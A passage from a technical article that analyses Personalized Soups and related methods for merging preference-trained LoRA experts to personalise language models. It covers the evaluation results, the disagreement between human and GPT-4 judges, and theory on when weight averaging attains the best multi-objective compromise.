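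Tulu-30B wrote both candidates to the same instruction, so they often differ only slightly. Reward models that had seen nothing but such pairs were less robust during PPO. Jang and colleagues therefore added a neutral answer and a negative answer for each prompt, and trained the reward model on four comparisons:

- GPT-4's choice beats the other candidate.
- A candidate beats the neutral answer.
- A candidate beats the negative answer.
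- The neutral answer beats the negative answer.

A reward model for friendliness trained on only the first kind of comparison would learn which of two jokes is better. With the other three, it also learns that a dry answer is worse than a joke and better than an insult. PPO needs those coarser distinctions because a model in training writes many answers that don't follow the preference at all.

Next, they trained one expert per preference with PPO, as a LoRA adapter, in a single pass over the prompts. The code that Jang and colleagues released allows answers of up to 512 tokens. To serve the elementary, concise and friendly user, the developer merges three of the six experts:

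θ = θ₀ + ⅓τ(elementary) + ⅓τ(concise) + ⅓τ(friendly)

The example command in the code lists three experts and no weights, so each presumably counts for a third.

### The merged model also reads the instructions

The paper does not specify whether the merged model receives the user's preferences in its prompt as well as through its weights. The code shows that it does, because its example command for Personalized Soups loads three experts and also adds all three instructions to the prompt.

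Untuned Tulu-7B can follow preference instructions to some extent without any merging, so we have to compare Personalized Soups with prompting alone to see what the experts add. GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups in 176 cases and prompting in 144, and called 80 a tie. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 8 percent of the time. Jang and colleagues report no test of the merged model without the instructions, which would have shown how much the merged weights contribute on their own.

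In the paper's sample answers to whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the tone and vocabulary change in the right direction, but some traits get lost. The elementary, concise and friendly answer ends "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!", while the expert, informative and unfriendly one discusses whether the banana is "paraphyletic with respect to the genus Musa". In a later test, Jang and colleagues added a sarcastic style. The elementary and concise answer in that style has 54 words, but the elementary and informative one has only 23 and no sarcasm.

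### The rival methods

Jang and colleagues compared Personalized Soups with five other methods, all built on Tulu-7B. The simplest is the untuned model, which gives all eight users the same answer. Ordinary RLHF tunes that model with PPO on a single reward, based on GPT-4's choices of which answer is better in general. Preference prompting adds the user's instructions to the untuned model's prompt.

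Multitask imitation trains one model on all six preferences to copy the responses GPT-4 picked. Tulu-30B generated those responses, so the trained model learns from a model about four times its size.

Prompted-MORL, the closest competitor to Personalized Soups, trains one model with PPO on all eight combinations of preferences. Each training prompt contains three instructions. A reward model scores the answer once for each, and PPO uses the average of the three scores. Changing the instructions changes the reward, so the model learns to use the instructions as preference weights. Unlike the usual weighted-reward training, Prompted-MORL serves all eight users with one model, which can process their requests in the same batch because only the prompts differ.

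Prompted-MORL worked better with a single reward model that reads the instructions than with several specialised ones. Jang and colleagues suspect this is because separate reward models score on different scales. Personalized Soups avoids this problem during training, since each expert learns from only one reward. The problem can return when the experts are merged, though, because an expert with a larger update shifts the average more.

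### How the win rate works

For the evaluation, Jang and colleagues chose 50 open-ended prompts from Koala, a set of test questions for chatbots. They deleted phrases that already asked for a certain kind of answer, such as an elementary one. A judge then compares two methods' answers on each of the user's three preferences separately. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the three scores add up to a total:

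score = H(expertise) + H(informativeness) + H(style)

A positive total is a win, a negative total is a loss, and zero is a tie. Suppose a judge finds answer A clearer than answer B, equally concise and less friendly. The total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, a tie. If A is also more concise, the total is 1 and A wins. The size of each difference doesn't count, so A would win even if it were only slightly clearer and more concise but openly rude to a user who wanted a friendly answer.

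The win rate over all prompts and users is wins divided by wins plus losses. Excluding ties makes close contests look more decisive. In the human comparison of Prompted-MORL with Personalized Soups, Prompted-MORL had 86 wins, 67 losses and 87 ties, a win rate of 86/153, or 56.2 percent. If each tie counted as half a win, it would be 54.0 percent.

### GPT-4 and the human judges

GPT-4 judged every pair of methods on all 50 prompts for each of the eight users. Jang and colleagues also hired 24 crowdworkers, who compared responses to 30 prompts per user. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, in percent. The last column gives averages calculated from the wins and losses in the paper's appendix.

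| Method | GPT-4 | Humans, main results | Humans, appendix counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 44.04 | 42.36 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 | 42.6 |
| Preference prompting | 51.68 | 44.74 | 47.4 |
| Multitask imitation | 52.99 | 52.20 | 57.5 |
| Prompted-MORL | 52.49 | 58.70 | 57.2 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.23 | 55.29 | 54.2 |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while the crowdworkers ranked Prompted-MORL first. In direct comparisons of the two, GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups 53.04 percent of the time, and the crowdworkers preferred Prompted-MORL in 56.21 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and call Personalized Soups competitive with Prompted-MORL. They also write that these two methods outperform all the others on average, but GPT-4 ranked multitask imitation second, ahead of Prompted-MORL.

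Another problem with the human results is that, for ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the win rate in the main results does not match the counts in the appendix. By the appendix counts, multitask imitation is narrowly ahead of Prompted-MORL, and Personalized Soups is third. The human judges did not rank Personalized Soups first in either version. The head-to-head result between Personalized Soups and Prompted-MORL is the same in both.

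Neither the human nor the GPT-4 head-to-head result is decisive. If each method were equally likely to win a comparison, a split at least as uneven as the human judges' 86 to 67 would occur about one time in seven, and one at least as uneven as GPT-4's 174 to 154 about three times in ten. Both calculations treat the judgements as independent, but the same prompts recur for all eight users, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

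The results for individual users show where the judges part ways. Each cell gives the wins for Personalized Soups and then those for Prompted-MORL.

| User wants | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| elementary, concise, friendly | 19–25 | 9–16 |
| elementary, concise, unfriendly | 24–18 | 15–7 |
| elementary, informative, friendly | 25–17 | 11–9 |
| elementary, informative, unfriendly | 21–23 | 2–8 |
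| expert, concise, friendly | 20–19 | 7–14 |
| expert, concise, unfriendly | 25–10 | 7–10 |
| expert, informative, friendly | 23–18 | 13–11 |
| expert, informative, unfriendly | 17–24 | 3–11 |
| All eight users | 174–154 | 67–86 |

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers favour the same method for six of the eight users. They disagree only about the two who want expert and concise answers. Those two users account for almost all of GPT-4's preference for Personalized Soups, which shrinks to 129 to 125 without them. The judges may disagree because crowdworkers cannot easily tell whether a short technical answer is written at PhD level or merely obscure. The pattern could also be chance, since there are so few judgements per user.

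### Test prompts and simulated users

Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to select models. During PPO training, they scored the model on these prompts at intervals and kept the version with the highest average reward. The released commands do this for ordinary RLHF, Prompted-MORL and each of the experts, but not for multitask imitation, and prompting has no versions to choose from. The methods that use reinforcement learning therefore had some advantage over multitask imitation and prompting. The selection does not clearly favour Personalized Soups over Prompted-MORL, although it is made once for each of a soup's three experts and only once for Prompted-MORL.

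GPT-4 both labelled the training data and judged the results, which affects the comparison with prompting too. A model could do well by learning what GPT-4 in particular rates as friendly or concise, so every method trained on its preference labels has an advantage over prompting. As a check on this, human judges also compared the two methods. In the appendix counts, they preferred Personalized Soups to prompting by 92 to 75, or 55 percent of the decided cases, which matches GPT-4's figure. The main results, however, report 62.5 percent.

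No real users took part, and the crowdworkers judged answers by the preferences of the eight invented users rather than their own. The experiment therefore shows how well a merged model displays three requested traits, but not whether people who choose those traits are happier with the answers. Ordinary RLHF beat all the other methods in GPT-4's comparisons of general helpfulness, which none of the preferences covered.

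### Sixteen combinations and the cost of covering them

One reason to merge models is that adding a new preference should take little extra training. To test this, Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, to friendly and unfriendly, which made 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 possible combinations of preferences. Personalized Soups required training two new experts and left the other six unchanged, while Prompted-MORL required retraining on all 16 combinations.

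GPT-4 then preferred Personalized Soups to the retrained Prompted-MORL in 59.06 percent of the decided comparisons, up from 53.04 percent with eight users. Prompted-MORL may have done worse because one model now had to cover twice as many combinations. No human judged this test, and with eight users GPT-4 had rated Personalized Soups more favourably against Prompted-MORL than people did.

Jang and colleagues argue that the training required grows as 2ⁿ for Prompted-MORL but only as n for Personalized Soups, where n is the number of preferences and each dimension has two. With the six preferences in their own experiments, 2ⁿ would be 64, but there are only eight users because each user chooses one preference from each pair. The exponent should be the number of dimensions, n/2.

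| Setting | Preferences (n) | 2ⁿ | Actual combinations | Experts to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs | 6 | 64 | 8 | 6 |
| Two pairs and four styles | 8 | 256 | 16 | 8 |
| Ten pairs | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 20 |

The number of preference combinations still grows exponentially as developers add dimensions, so merging has an advantage when there are many dimensions. Adding options to an existing dimension increases the number much more slowly. If the other two dimensions stay the same, each new style adds only four combinations.

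Prompted-MORL covers all its combinations in one training run, so the eight-user experiment took one PPO run for Prompted-MORL and six for Personalized Soups. Adding the new styles brought the totals to two and eight. Merging saves work only if a Prompted-MORL run has to get much longer as the number of combinations grows, or if developers add preferences often enough to make retraining a burden. A model trained on many combinations might also handle new ones without training on them, but Jang and colleagues did not test this.

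### Later use as a baseline

Jang and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, when others were already using it as a baseline. *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) repeats their experiment most closely. It uses the same base model, six preferences, eight users, 50 prompts and win-rate rule, with GPT-4 as the only judge. The new method keeps the experts separate and mixes their predictions for each next token. A small control model, with 160 million parameters, uses the text so far to set each expert's weight in the mix.

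Zhou and colleagues report that their method had a higher average win rate than every other method they tested. They object that merging fixes the experts' shares before the model has read the prompt. Their example is a user who wants a humorous, harmless and non-technical poem about tulips. The humorous expert could probably write it alone, but averaging it with the other two can remove the humour. This is plausible, because with equal shares each expert contributes only a third of its update. However, unlike merging, their method requires training a control model on all the combinations of preferences and running several experts side by side for every answer.

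Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also object, in *PAD*, that Personalized Soups needs a separate reward and expert for each preference and cannot accommodate a preference that has no expert. Their alternative leaves the language model unchanged and guides its word choices with a single reward model that takes the user's preferences as input.

Some of the same researchers later tested Personalized Soups on a Llama-3 model with eight billion parameters. In *Persona-judge*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the prompts of Jang and colleagues but scored the answers on helpfulness and harmlessness instead of the original traits. The results depended heavily on how the answers were scored. Averaged over four reward scores, Personalized Soups came last with 0.33, behind rewarded soups at 0.80 and the base model at 0.87. Most of the shortfall comes from one helpfulness reward model, which scored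 it at −0.72 and every other method at 0.87 or higher. But when GPT-4 evaluated the answers, Personalized Soups had win rates of 72 percent on helpfulness and 92 percent on harmlessness, compared with 34 and 64 percent for rewarded soups. Both methods average the weights of experts, so the gap probably reflects how Zhang and colleagues trained or prompted the experts.

Merging in equal shares is an obvious weakness, and in *Spectral Souping*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) tuned the merging weights of Personalized Soups before comparing it with their own method. They used Gemma 3 models to answer general questions, write prompts for an image generator, and coach users on sleep. Their method trains between 15 and 32 specialised models per task and adds up their next-token scores, weighted by coefficients learned from a user's feedback. It beat Personalized Soups on all three tasks.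 Averaged over five simulated users per task, their method reached between 72 and 88 percent of the performance of a model trained for that user alone. This is stronger evidence against plain merging than the earlier comparisons because the baseline's weights were tuned, though this comparison also lacked real users.

Better coefficients can also improve merging. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, estimated them from 100 choices by each simulated user. On three tasks, the users preferred the resulting models to an equal merge of all the experts in 64 to 92 percent of decided comparisons. This equal merge is a weaker baseline than the one in Jang and colleagues' work, because it includes experts for traits the user may not care about, while Personalized Soups merges only the three the user has picked.

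The three opposed pairs are also used to test models without any merging. *PersonaVLM* (2026) uses a benchmark named after Personalized Soups, with 600 test cases for each of the three dimensions. In each case, the model must pick which of two responses fits the user's preference. This tests whether a model can recognise a concise or friendly answer, which is easier than writing one that is both.

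## Whether the averaged model is the best available compromise

A merged model can beat prompting, as Personalized Soups did, and still be worse than the model that training on the weighted reward would have produced for the same user. Under the second premise this cannot happen, because for any preference weights μ, some average of the experts is as good as any model that training could have found.

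The premise is exactly true in one simple case and false in another that is almost as simple.

### Rewards that curve equally in every direction

Picture each reward as a smooth hill over the space of parameters, with its expert at the top. Close to the top, a smooth hill is nearly quadratic. In the simplest version, it falls away equally fast in every direction:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − cᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

The curvature cᵢ is how quickly reward i drops as the model moves away from expert i. To find the best model for a user, set the derivative of the weighted reward to zero:

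μ₁c₁(θ − θ₁) + … + μₙcₙ(θ − θₙ) = 0

Solving for θ gives

θ = (μ₁c₁θ₁ + … + μₙcₙθₙ) / (μ₁c₁ + … + μₙcₙ)

This is an average of the experts with non-negative coefficients that sum to one. The set of all such averages is the experts' convex hull, which is a line segment for two experts and a triangle for three. So the second premise holds here, no matter how many parameters the model has.

However, the best λ is proportional to μ times the curvature, not to μ alone. Take two experts at a distance of 1, with equal preference weights and curvatures of 1 and 4. The second reward falls four times as fast, so the best compromise is closer to the second expert, with coefficients of (0.2, 0.8). This model scores 0.40 less than a hypothetical model that maximizes both rewards, while the model with λ = μ scores 0.625 less. Rescaling a reward also changes the best λ, because multiplying a reward by four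 multiplies its curvature by four. For captions scored by BLEU1 and ROUGE, Rame and colleagues found that λ = μ worked well enough in practice.

### A bound for unequal curvature

In a real network, a parameter that strongly affects brevity may hardly affect completeness. Rame and colleagues therefore let each reward have a different curvature for each parameter. With two rewards, write cᵢʲ for the curvature of reward i along parameter j. The best value of that parameter puts this coefficient on the second expert:

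λʲ = μ₂c₂ʲ / (μ₁c₁ʲ + μ₂c₂ʲ)

This is the earlier rule applied to one parameter at a time. But merging uses a single λ for all of them, and the weighted reward it loses is

loss = Σⱼ pⱼ(λ − λʲ)², where pⱼ = (μ₁c₁ʲ + μ₂c₂ʲ)(θ₁ʲ − θ₂ʲ)²

A parameter on which the experts agree has pⱼ = 0 and adds nothing to the loss. The best single λ is the average of the ideal coefficients λʲ, weighted by pⱼ, and the remaining loss is proportional to their variance.

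To limit that spread, Rame and colleagues use a ratio M. For each parameter, they divide the larger of the two curvatures by the smaller, and M is the largest result. If M is 4, no parameter affects one reward more than four times as strongly as the other, in terms of curvature. Let Δ₁ be the amount of reward 1 lost by using the second expert instead of the first, and Δ₂ the amount of reward 2 lost by the opposite swap. Then

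loss ≤ μ₁²μ₂²(MΔ₁ − Δ₂)(MΔ₂ − Δ₁) / {[μ₁μ₂(M − 1)² + M] · (μ₁Δ₁ + μ₂Δ₂)}

If M is 1, the rewards have the same curvature and the loss is zero. For larger M, suppose two experts each score 1 on their own reward and 0 on the other, and a user weights the two rewards equally. The best merge then scores 0.75, whatever M is.

| M | Largest possible loss | Highest score that any model could reach |
|---|---|---|
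| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.99 |

As M grows, the highest possible score approaches 1, the score of a model that maximizes both rewards, and the bound no longer rules anything out. This is a problem in practice because M is the worst ratio among billions of parameters, so a single parameter that matters for brevity but is almost irrelevant to completeness is enough to make it huge.

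Rame and colleagues also use the bound to explain why their soups did worse on opposed rewards. They reason that more diverse rewards should have more different curvatures, which would make M larger. That is possible, but rewards can conflict without having different curvatures. If two reward surfaces have the same shape but distant peaks, the rewards conflict strongly, yet M is 1 and the best merge loses nothing.

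### A two-parameter example

Xie and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand, which they use to argue for training the experts on mixtures of rewards. The model has two parameters, x and y, and the rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The first expert is at (1, 1) and the second is at (3, −1). The two rewards have the same curvature along x, but the second reward's curvature along y is four times the first's, so M is 4. The user in this example has μ = (0.5, 0.5).

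Setting each derivative to zero gives the best model overall. Along x, (x − 1) + (x − 3) = 0, so x = 2. Along y, (y − 1) + 4(y + 1) = 0, so y = −0.6.

Merging can only reach points on the line between the experts. With coefficient λ on the second expert, the merged model is at (1 + 2λ, 1 − 2λ), and its weighted reward is

R = −4λ² − 10(1 − λ)²

The derivative is zero when 8λ = 20(1 − λ), which gives λ = 5/7.

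| Model | Position | r₁ | r₂ | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | (1, 1) | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Second expert | (3, −1) | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| Merge with λ = μ | (2, 0) | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Best merge, λ = 5/7 | (2.43, −0.43) | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Best model overall | (2, −0.6) | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.6 |

Setting λ = μ loses 0.9. The best λ reduces this loss by about 0.64, but no merge can remove the remaining 9/35 (about 0.26). With Δ₁ = 8 and Δ₂ = 20, the bound allows a loss of 0.62, more than twice the actual 0.26.

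The best model needs a coefficient of 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y. The single value 5/7, about 0.71, is a compromise that is closer to 0.8 because errors in y matter more.

Even the best merge is not on the Pareto front. A model trained with a weight of 0.51 on the second reward would be at about (2.02, −0.61) and score −3.64 and −1.56, which beats the best merge on both rewards. Yet averaging works well here by the standard of linear mode connectivity. The merge at (2, 0) scores −2 and −5, far above the averages of the experts' scores, which are −4 and −10.

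Rame and colleagues point out that the loss comes from using one coefficient for every parameter, and that merging rules with separate coefficients exist. These would solve Xie and colleagues' example, but they are not enough in general, because the effect of one parameter on a reward can depend on another parameter. Suppose the rewards are −(x² + y²) and −(2(x − 1)² + 2(x − 1)y + 2y²). The experts are at (0, 0) and (1, 0). With equal weights on the rewards, the best model is at (0.625, 0.125), which averaging the experts can't reach even with separate coefficients, because both have y = 0.

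### The exact optimum under a KL penalty

Preference training usually has a KL penalty, and with that penalty we can write down the best compromise exactly. Shi and colleagues assume that each expert has fully optimised its reward with the same β and the same reference model π₀. They then put the weighted reward into the exact solution for a single reward:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((μ₁r₁ + … + μₙrₙ)/β)

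Because the weights sum to one, π₀ equals π₀^μ₁ × … × π₀^μₙ. Grouping each of these factors with the matching reward recovers the experts:

π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^μ₁ × … × πₙ(y|x)^μₙ

The ideal model's probability for an answer is the product of the experts' probabilities for it, each raised to the power μᵢ, rescaled so that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. The formula doesn't contain the rewards, so in principle the experts alone are enough to construct the ideal model for any user.

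This example assumes that the earlier question about the tides has three possible answers. The last two columns show two ways to combine the experts with equal weight.

| Answer | Brevity expert | Completeness expert | Ordinary average | Normalised product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two sentences | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 30% |
| one paragraph | 25% | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| two pages | 5% | 70% | 37.5% | 30% |

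The ordinary average mostly gives one of the two extremes. The product makes the paragraph the likeliest answer, because neither expert considers it improbable.

The derivation also supports part of the quadratic theory. Shi and colleagues note that a model's reward minus its KL penalty falls short of the best possible value by exactly β times the KL divergence from the ideal model. For each expert's own objective, the ideal model is that expert. Near an expert, the curvature of this divergence depends on how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters. If the experts are close together, this sensitivity is nearly the same for all of them, so their objectives have nearly equal curvature and λ = μ should be nearly optimal. The argument weakens as the experts move apart, and it doesn't cover raw rewards, which researchers usually plot.

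### Experts that differ only in the last layer

Averaging weights produces the normalised product if the experts differ only in a final linear layer. This layer multiplies the model's internal vector h by a matrix W to get a score for each possible next token. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them into probabilities. If two experts share all the earlier layers, they have the same h, so the merged model's scores are

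(λ₁W₁ + λ₂W₂)h = λ₁W₁h + λ₂W₂h

Exponentiating a weighted sum gives a product of powers, so the merged probabilities are proportional to π₁^λ₁ × π₂^λ₂. When λ = μ, this is the ideal model for a one-token answer.

Longer answers introduce an error because the merged model rescales its probabilities at every token, whereas the ideal model rescales once over all complete answers. Suppose both experts choose between two openings with equal probability. After opening A, they agree on how to continue. After opening B, one expert picks the first of two continuations 90 percent of the time, and the other picks the second 90 percent of the time. The merged model uses each opening half the time because it doesn't take the later disagreement into account when choosing one. The ideal model favors openings after which the experts agree. It multiplies the weight on B by 2√(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.6, so it uses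 A in 62.5 percent of its answers and B in 37.5 percent.

Preference experts usually differ in many layers, so the linear case doesn't describe them.

### A network whose best compromise no merge can reach

Shi and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, the best model is not always one of the averaged models. Their proof uses a tiny network that chooses among three answers. Rewards 1, 2 and 3 each give one point to the answer with the same number and nothing to the other two. The reference model picks each answer equally often, and the KL penalty's weight, β, is 1.

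The network has three hidden neurons, each on a path from the input to one answer. Each path has two weights, one into the neuron and one out of it, and the answer's score is their product. In expert 1, both weights on the path to answer 1 are 1 and every other weight is 0, so its scores are (1, 0, 0), which is optimal for reward 1. Experts 2 and 3 have the same arrangement on the paths to answers 2 and 3. In a merged model, both weights on path i become λᵢ, so the scores are (λ₁², λ₂², λ₃²).

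For a user with μ = (0, 1/3, 2/3), the ideal model has scores of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or those scores with the same constant added to each, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A merged model can reach these scores only if λ₂ is at least √(1/3), about 0.58, and λ₃ is at least √(2/3), about 0.82. These minimums add up to 1.39, but the coefficients must sum to 1, so no merge produces the ideal model.

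The proof shows that, for networks in general, some average is not always optimal, so guaranteeing this requires further assumptions about the network or its training. It does not show how large the loss is in real models or how often it occurs. The loss is small in the tiny network, where the best merge, at roughly λ = (0, 0.3, 0.7), achieves about 88 percent of the ideal model's improvement over the reference model, counting the KL penalty. The failure also depends on which weights differ between the experts. If all three shared the weights into the hidden neurons and differed only in the weights out of them, the same three behaviours would merge perfectly. Shi and colleagues choose the weights by hand and do not show that training would produce them.

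The obstacle in this network is that merging shrinks each path twice, once per layer. If the coefficients did not have to sum to one, λ = (0, 0.58, 0.82) would give the ideal model.

The theorem also covers most of the other penalties that Shi and colleagues consider, and for some of these, merging fails even with a single linear layer. Averaging the experts' linear layers always gives a product of powers of their probabilities, which is the right combination for the KL penalty but not for the others. If the two models in the KL formula are swapped, for example, the best compromise is closer to a harmonic mean of the experts' probabilities. Shi and colleagues add that even when some λ is optimal, it can depend on μ in complicated ways, so setting λ = μ may still do badly.

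### What experts reveal without a penalty

A second theorem by Shi and colleagues applies to every method that combines trained experts, including their own. Suppose training has no penalty and a prompt has four possible answers.

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Equal-weight reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| second | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| third | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fourth | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The first expert always gives the first answer, and the second expert always gives the second. A user who weights the rewards equally would do best with the fourth. Swapping the rewards of the third and fourth answers leaves the experts' behavior unchanged but makes the third answer the best compromise. Any method that uses only the experts and the reference model must produce the same result in both cases, so it misses the best compromise in at least one. Choosing between the third and fourth answers at random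 would give an average reward of 0.25 in either case, half of the maximum possible. Shi and colleagues prove that with suitably chosen rewards the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

A KL penalty prevents this because it keeps the probability of any answer the reference model can give above zero. Each expert's probabilities then rank every answer, even those it almost never gives. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the first expert gives the fourth answer 29 percent of the time and the third 17 percent. Combining the two experts makes the fourth answer the most likely, at 35 percent. Shi and colleagues call penalties with this property barrier functions. Some common measures of difference, such as total variation and chi-squared, lack it, and the theorem also applies to them.

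In theory, a weak penalty is enough. With β = 0.05, the first expert produces the fourth answer about once in 22,000 attempts and the third about once in 485 million, and the normalised product still produces the fourth answer 99.99 percent of the time. But this result depends on the ratio between two tiny probabilities being accurate in the experts. PPO trains on answers that the model generates, so those answers would hardly ever include either one.

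Shi and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect experts. Let L be the largest error in any expert's log-probability for any answer, and let K be a limit on the KL divergence from the reference model to the experts. The normalised product then falls short of the ideal by at most 2e^K × L, measured in units of β. In the example with β = 1, the factor 2e^K is about 2.5. With β = 0.05, K is about 16 and the factor is about 20 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Shi and colleagues expect K to be small in practice, because the penalty and early stopping keep models near the reference. They acknowledge that their analysis mostly assumes training can set each answer's probability freely, which ignores the limits of a real network.

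### Measured gaps

The theorems don't establish how much real users would lose. Rame and colleagues' captioning results suggest that averaging two experts misses some better compromises. The front improved when they added a third model, trained on the equal-weight reward, which could not have happened if averages of the two experts had already included the best compromises. They accept this as a limit on their second hypothesis.

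In 2025 Xie and colleagues compared merging with weighted-reward training on long answers to factual questions, using T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters. With three rewards, for factuality, relevance and completeness, the front from weighted-reward training dominated the merged one, although this result comes from a plot and no number is given. The results with two rewards at a time seem to favour merging, but they are weaker evidence. For completeness and relevance, for instance, the merged front had a hypervolume (the area it covers) of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for weighted-reward training. However, the merged front had 11 points and the other only three, and extra points on a front always increase its hypervolume.

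Another way to estimate how much merging loses is to compare it with the normalised product, which Shi and colleagues approximate one token at a time. In their 2024 experiments on Llama-2 models with seven billion parameters, the product clearly beat merging on every pairing of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three weighted equally, its overall reward was 12.8 percent higher than merging's. Weighted-reward training balanced harmlessness and humour better than either method.

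Xie and colleagues ran a similar comparison a year later, also on Llama-2 7B, and found almost no difference between merging and the product. Their respective hypervolumes were 1.06 and 1.08 for helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.12 and 1.09 for helpfulness and humour, and 0.61 and 0.62 for two summary rewards. Averaging weights instead of predictions apparently did little harm in these experiments. Xie and colleagues' own method, which merges experts trained on mixed rewards, found better trade-offs, reaching 1.24 on the first pair. Part of that lead may come from a further step that enlarges the merged update. Hypervolume measures only raw reward, so a model that has drifted further from the reference can score higher without being a better solution to the penalised problem.

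Poor coefficients alone can lose much of the attainable reward. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) found that setting λ = μ lost up to 24.7 percent of the weighted reward attainable with the best available coefficients, with the largest loss on a summarisation task. This loss corresponds to the 0.64 that a better λ recovers in the two-parameter example. It does not include the remaining gap to weighted-reward training, which is 0.26 in the example. Kong and colleagues trace part of the loss to prompts that need different coefficients for the same user. They also argue that using one λ for all layers restricts which compromises a merged model can reach, as using one λ for x and y does in the example.

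*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that the experts may differ so much that the merged model does poorly on every objective. It also says that weighted-reward training never specialises in any one objective, so the resulting model may do well on some and badly on others.

### Weighted-reward training as a yardstick

Weighted-reward training, the standard in all these comparisons, doesn't always find the best model either. Merged models sometimes score higher, which would be impossible if the weighted-reward models were optimal. Rame and colleagues cite evidence that training directly on the correct weighted sum can give poor results, because the objectives pull the parameters in conflicting directions or their rewards vary on different scales. A small gap between the two methods may therefore mean that merging works well, or that the weighted-reward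 run went badly.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, tested the yardstick on toy problems with a known Pareto front. The prompt x and the answer y are each a number between 0 and 1. Models trained with DPO on preferences from a weighted combination of two rewards missed large parts of the front. One weighting yields only one compromise per prompt, so some of this is unavoidable, but in one of the problems other weightings would not help. Its rewards are

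r₁ = (x + y)²

r₂ = log((1 + x)/(1 + y))

Raising y increases the first reward and lowers the second, so every answer from 0 to 1 is on the front for a given prompt. But any weighted sum of the two rewards is convex in y, so its maximum is at y = 0 or y = 1 for every choice of μ, never in between. A model that gave each extreme answer half the time would score higher on average, on both rewards, than one that always answered in the middle, but it would be little use to someone who wants a moderate answer every time. Agnihotri came closer to the true front by maximising one reward while keeping the other above a chosen minimum.

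## Describing a user by weights and choosing the mixture

The comparisons so far were based on known preference weights μ for each user and the assumption that the weighted reward accurately measures that user's satisfaction. This is the third premise, that a few weights can describe a user, but some ordinary wishes can't be described this way. Most users also never state any weights, so developers must find the merging coefficients λ another way.

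### A fixed rate of exchange

Under the premise, a user's satisfaction is μ₁r₁ + … + μₙrₙ, which researchers call linear utility, so the user always trades one objective for another at the same rate. Someone with μ = (0.8, 0.2) for brevity and completeness would give up four points of completeness for one more point of brevity, even if the answer were already a single sentence. Rame and colleagues assume linear utility in their theory and acknowledge that it cannot represent every kind of human preference.

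Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on brevity and completeness. With weight μ₁ on brevity and 1 − μ₁ on completeness, their weighted rewards are μ₁, 1 − μ₁ and 0.4. One of the first two is always at least 0.5, so the balanced model never has the highest reward, whatever the weights. But a user who needs answers that are tolerable on both counts would choose it.

Tchebycheff scalarization can express this user's wish. It measures how far each score falls short of the ideal, multiplies each shortfall by its weight, and judges a model by the largest result. With an ideal of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.5 for the two extreme models and 0.3 for the balanced one, so the balanced one ranks first. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), this formula can reach every part of a Pareto front, including the parts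 that curve inwards. However, taking a maximum creates kinks where the gradient is undefined, so training converges slowly. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take a user's preferences as input, found that a smoothed version was the most robust on fronts with strong inward curves.

The formula matters less if the objectives hardly conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used Tchebycheff scalarization to improve the software that surrounds an AI agent, and by the end of one search a single design was best on both objectives. The formula also matters less when merging works well. If two experts score (1, 0) and (0, 1) and linear mode connectivity holds, their equal merge scores at least (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives. A developer who searches for λ can also rank candidates by their worst shortfall instead of their weighted sum, since the search needs no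 gradients.

### A minimum level of safety

Other users require a minimum level of one quality before they consider any others. For example, someone might want the most helpful model with a safety score of at least 0.9.

| Choice | Model taken (safety, helpfulness) | Model refused | What linear weights would have to imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.91, 0.5 | 0.89, 0.9 | one point of safety is worth more than 20 points of helpfulness |
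| Second | 0.91, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.2 | one point of safety is worth less than 3.75 points of helpfulness |

Both choices are sensible, but no pair of weights produces both, because this user has no fixed rate for trading helpfulness against safety. Just below the minimum, the user would give up any amount of helpfulness for a little more safety, but above it they would give up none.

A search can enforce the minimum by discarding every mixture that scores below 0.9 on safety and choosing the most helpful of the rest. But the safety score is an average over test prompts, so a mixture could score 0.95 and still occasionally give a dangerous answer, which is presumably what this user most wants to avoid.

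### Metrics outside the training rewards

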